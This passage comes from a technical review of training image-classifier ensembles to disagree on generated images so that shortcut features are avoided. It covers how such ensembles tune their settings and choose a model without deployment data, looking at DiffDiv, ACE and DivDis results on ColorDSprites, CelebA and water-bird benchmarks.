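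These studies show what pretrained generators produce and how the images affect labelled training. None of them trained models to disagree on the images, so they don't show whether such images would make an ensemble more useful. Kua and Song also note that gains from pretrained generators come partly from the outside images the generators were trained on. In earlier comparisons on natural-image benchmarks, real images retrieved from the generator's training collection matched or beat the generated ones. If that collection is available, engineers could search it for real conflict inputs and avoid generation artefacts, although the retrieved images might still differ from the ensemble's training images in other recognisable ways.

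## How can settings and models be chosen without deployment data?

Engineers who have a generator must still decide how long to train it, how strongly to reward disagreement and which of the resulting models to use. Each decision requires a measure of success, and the most convenient is performance on real images that break the correlation. A method that trains without deployment data can therefore still depend on such data to choose its settings.

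### The disagreement weight

To choose DiffDiv's disagreement weight $\gamma$, Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 models at values from 0.001 to 10. They trained the models to disagree on real decorrelated images and measured the diversity of the predictions on a separate set of such images. For each loss, they picked the value at which the accuracy and diversity curves crossed, which gave weights of 0.1 to 0.2 for the KL loss and 5 for the L2 loss.

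They then used the same weights with diffusion images. This probably doesn't favour the diffusion images over the real ones, since weights chosen for real images may suit generated images less well. But the reported results still depend on decorrelated data, and a developer without such data could not have chosen the weights this way.

Tuning on held-out generated images would avoid the problem but could reward the wrong solution. A model that recognises generated images and reverses the colour rule on them adds a lot of diversity on those images and loses no accuracy on real ones.

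### When to stop the generator

Scimeca and colleagues propose a stopping rule that finds the originative phase without the classifier they used to count new combinations. Engineers save the generator at several points in training, train an ensemble on images from each saved version, and compare these ensembles with one trained without a disagreement loss. The best stopping point is where diversity has risen a lot with little loss of accuracy. On the coloured shapes, the rule selected roughly the originative phase under all five losses.

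Both halves of the rule are necessary, because maximal diversity can come with almost no accuracy, as it did in one SED ensemble.

The epochs given for DiffDiv differ between parts of the paper:

| Dataset | Example images | Main ensemble comparison | Highest diversity, according to the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 25 | 100 | about 20 |
| UTKFace | 800 | 800 | about 800 |
| CelebA | 1,000 | 1,200 | about 1,000 |

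For ColorDSprites, the main comparison used a generator trained about five times as long as the one with the highest diversity. This difference may not matter much, because Scimeca and colleagues report similar diversity over broad ranges of epochs. But these figures don't show that applying the rule in advance would have selected the generators they used. For CelebA, 1,200 epochs was also the end of training, so a later stopping point might have been better.

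It is also unclear whether the rule works without decorrelated images. Ensembles trained on images from very early generators gave nearly uniform predictions. This suggests that the researchers measured diversity on real images, because models can easily disagree on the shapeless smears that such generators produce. If those real images were decorrelated, as in the weight tuning, the rule used decorrelated images too. A developer has only correlated real images and generated ones. On the correlated images, any disagreement means that at least one model is wrong. On the generated images, the rule might favour the worst generator, because its output is the easiest to recognise as generated.

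### How much accuracy did pruning recover?

Disagreement training lowered average accuracy, so Scimeca and colleagues tested how much of it returned when they kept only part of each ensemble. These are accuracies on images with the same correlation as the training data, with the five disagreement losses averaged:

| Dataset | Diffusion images: all models | Diffusion images: after pruning | No disagreement loss: all models | No disagreement loss: after pruning |
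|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 82.1% | 90.4% | 100% | 100% |
| UTKFace | 81.4% | 83.6% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | 71.7% | 77.3% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

Pruning recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy on ColorDSprites. On UTKFace, it helped the ordinary ensemble as much as the diverse one, so the gap between them did not shrink.

The pruning also used information that a developer would not have. It kept every model that the cue test had identified as leaving the shortcut, then added others until the group contained between 15% and 99% of the ensemble. The cue test needs labelled images on which the features conflict, and a developer who had those could use them to choose a model directly. Without them, a developer can measure accuracy only on correlated images. Colour models can score 100% on those, so ranking by accuracy would tend to discard the models the method is meant to find.

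After pruning, the models kept with the L2 loss on ColorDSprites averaged 86.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 26 points. If that is the spread across models, and none does worse than guessing, about a fifth of them must be close to guessing and nearly all the others almost perfect. All seven models that had moved away from colour were among those kept. If the researchers chose the other kept models for their accuracy, at least three of the seven were probably close to guessing.

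### Tuning on a validation loss

ACE has a better-founded procedure. Daniels and colleagues score each training run by adding the classification loss on held-out labelled images to ACE's disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled target images. Engineers can vary the weight of the disagreement loss during training, but it is always 1 in the score. The lower bound on the conflict rate also stays fixed, so the scores of different runs are comparable. The run with the lowest score determines the settings and the stopping point.

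Daniels and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between this score and ACE's test accuracy across five datasets. For DivDis and D-BAT, the same kind of score predicted test accuracy well only when the conflict rate suited the loss.

The labelled half alone was misleading for ACE, because lower loss on held-out images of the training type went with lower test accuracy. Lee and colleagues had found that accuracy on such images was enough to tune DivDis on the water birds, but that version of the dataset contained some birds on the wrong background. Daniels and colleagues found that, with complete correlations, the labelled loss was uncorrelated with DivDis's test accuracy.

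Engineers can also estimate the conflict rate from the validation loss. Suppose a quarter of the target images are conflict inputs, and a colour head and a shape head are each 99% confident. ACE selects as many images as the bound allows and penalises the heads for agreeing on them. If the bound is at most 0.25, all the selected images can be conflict inputs, and the loss per image is about 0.02. At a bound of 0.3, one selected image in six has to be an ordinary red triangle or blue square, on which the heads confidently agree, and the average loss rises to about 0.79. At 0.5 it reaches 2.32. Engineers can therefore train with several bounds and keep the highest one before the loss rises.

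The signal was very strong on the joined digit images and moderate on the water birds and celebrity faces. But the researchers used the true conflict rates and test performance to set the threshold for how large a rise counts. They call this choice ad hoc and say future work should test whether it carries over to other datasets. The procedure also needs many training runs.

Generated images could take the place of the held-out target images, and the estimate would even measure the right quantity, since the bound has to fit the images on which the models disagree. For the score to be useful, however, low loss on generated images would have to go with high accuracy in deployment. In the ACE experiments, the validation and test inputs came from the same setting. With generated inputs, two further conditions would have to hold:

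- The generator must separate the intended feature from every competing feature that matters in deployment.
- The models must not be able to recognise generated images.

A violation of the second condition might be visible in the estimate. If a model reverses the colour rule on every generated image, the loss stays low even when the bound is close to 1. A generator trained on correlated images is unlikely to produce almost only conflict inputs, so a bound that high could indicate a violation. This check seems to be untested.

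### Choosing a head with a few labels

None of these scores identifies the intended feature. A colour head and a shape head can both be excellent, and someone has to say which one the designers want. In DivDis, a person labels the few target images on which the heads disagree most, and the most accurate head wins. The measure of disagreement on an image $x$ is the sum of the differences between the heads' predictions,

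$$\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|.$$

If the colour head gives a blue triangle a 0.05 probability of label 1 and the shape head gives it 0.95, the two heads differ by 0.9. On a red triangle they might differ by 0.02.

Choosing between heads takes more labels when the heads are imperfect. If the shape head is right on 80% of the conflict inputs and the colour head on the other 20%, a single label selects the wrong head one time in five. With the default of 16 labels, the error rate falls to about 0.4%, assuming the mistakes are independent. On the joined digit-and-photograph images, Lee and colleagues needed only one label when they ranked the images, but 32 when they picked them at random.

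They also prove how many randomly chosen labels are always enough. To find the best of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$, it takes

$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. With a gap of 50 percentage points and a 95% chance of success, that is 36 labels for two heads and 67 for an ensemble of 100. With a gap of ten points, the larger ensemble would need 1,659, though choosing the second-best model would then cost only ten points of accuracy.

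Choosing among many candidates with very few labeled examples is risky. Delzer and Bender warn that a wide search over settings can select a model that classifies two rare validation examples correctly by chance. If 100 models guessed randomly between two labels, about 25 would classify both examples correctly.

The selection step worked well on real target data. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the correlation in training was complete. DivDis used two heads and 16 labels.

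| Intended feature | Shortcut | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth | lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness | smile | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The unlabelled images in these tests were real target data, so the results don't show how well selection works with generated images. The chest X-ray experiment also required knowing which images contained the shortcut, a drain, because Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed one. Even with this information, the score for patients without a drain rose only from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

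### Can people label generated images?

If shape is the intended feature, a person can label one of DiffDiv's green hearts as a heart. The designers need to specify the intended feature, but they don't need any images from deployment.

*ImageNet-D* (2024) describes a benchmark of diffusion-generated images with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. The people who checked its labels answered two yes-or-no questions. The first was whether they could recognise the named object, with a reminder that it might look unusual. The second was whether the object in the image could be used as that object. Questions like these could screen out failed images without also removing conflict inputs for looking odd.

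Other images have no clear answer. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify objects in a widely used set of images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People's agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On cleaner images made for the study, agreement was 0.98 and 0.80, though the researchers had also chosen object classes that are easy to recognise. A person might therefore label an image reliably by one feature but not the other.

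The quality of the generator matters too. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) showed rows of generated images to ten people. Each row was supposed to change gradually from one class to another, but the participants saw no change in eight of the 30 rows. Five of those eight were among the ten rows of shoes and bags, for which the generator was poorly trained. Current generators are much better, but DiffDiv deliberately stops training its small generators early.

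DivDis's ranking may put the worst images first, because unclear images can cause the most disagreement. In an ensemble of 94 colour models and six shape models, $94\times6=564$ pairs of models disagree on a clear blue triangle, while $50\times50=2{,}500$ pairs disagree on a smear that splits the models evenly. The smear therefore ranks higher, and whatever label a person gives it helps the models that happen to match. Engineers would need to let people reject images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) did this with a "not clear" button.

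Burgert and colleagues also criticise an earlier experiment in which people answered by clicking on silhouettes of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. In model selection, such a nudge could determine which model is chosen. If the designers want people to judge by shape, it is safer to say so in the instructions.

### Correct answers from the wrong rule

Selecting a model using generated images can yield one that fails in deployment, even if the labels are perfect. The last column of this table shows a model that follows colour on real images and reverses the colour rule whenever it detects a generated one.

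| Generated image | Label by shape | Colour model | Shape model | Model that recognises the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last model is as accurate as the shape model on the two conflict inputs. If people label only those inputs, the selection step can't distinguish the two models, and the chosen one may go back to using colour in deployment. Labelling a few generated red triangles and blue squares as well would reveal the difference. It would not reveal that a model relies on texture, though, if the generator never separates texture from shape.

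*Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) warns that testing a model on data from the same generator that produced its training data gives a biased estimate of its performance, and recommends test sets from separately trained generators. In disagreement training, a second generator could expose models that depend on a quirk of the first, but generators of the same type trained on the same images may share many quirks.

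A biased estimate of performance can still be used to choose a model if it ranks the models correctly. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) shows that, under certain conditions, synthetic data can do this even if its distribution differs from the real one. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) tested synthetic validation sets on anomaly detectors, which recognise images that don't belong to a known class. Sets with diffusion-generated anomalies identified the best model in seven of eight cases, without real validation data. But a detector only has to separate normal images from unusual ones, while a model chosen from a diverse ensemble has to be correct about an unusual image for the right reason.

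Designers can also use the training images to check why each head makes its predictions, by mapping the image regions it relies on. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so a single training image was enough to choose between them. Such maps can't show whether a head relies on colour or shape when both occupy the same pixels.
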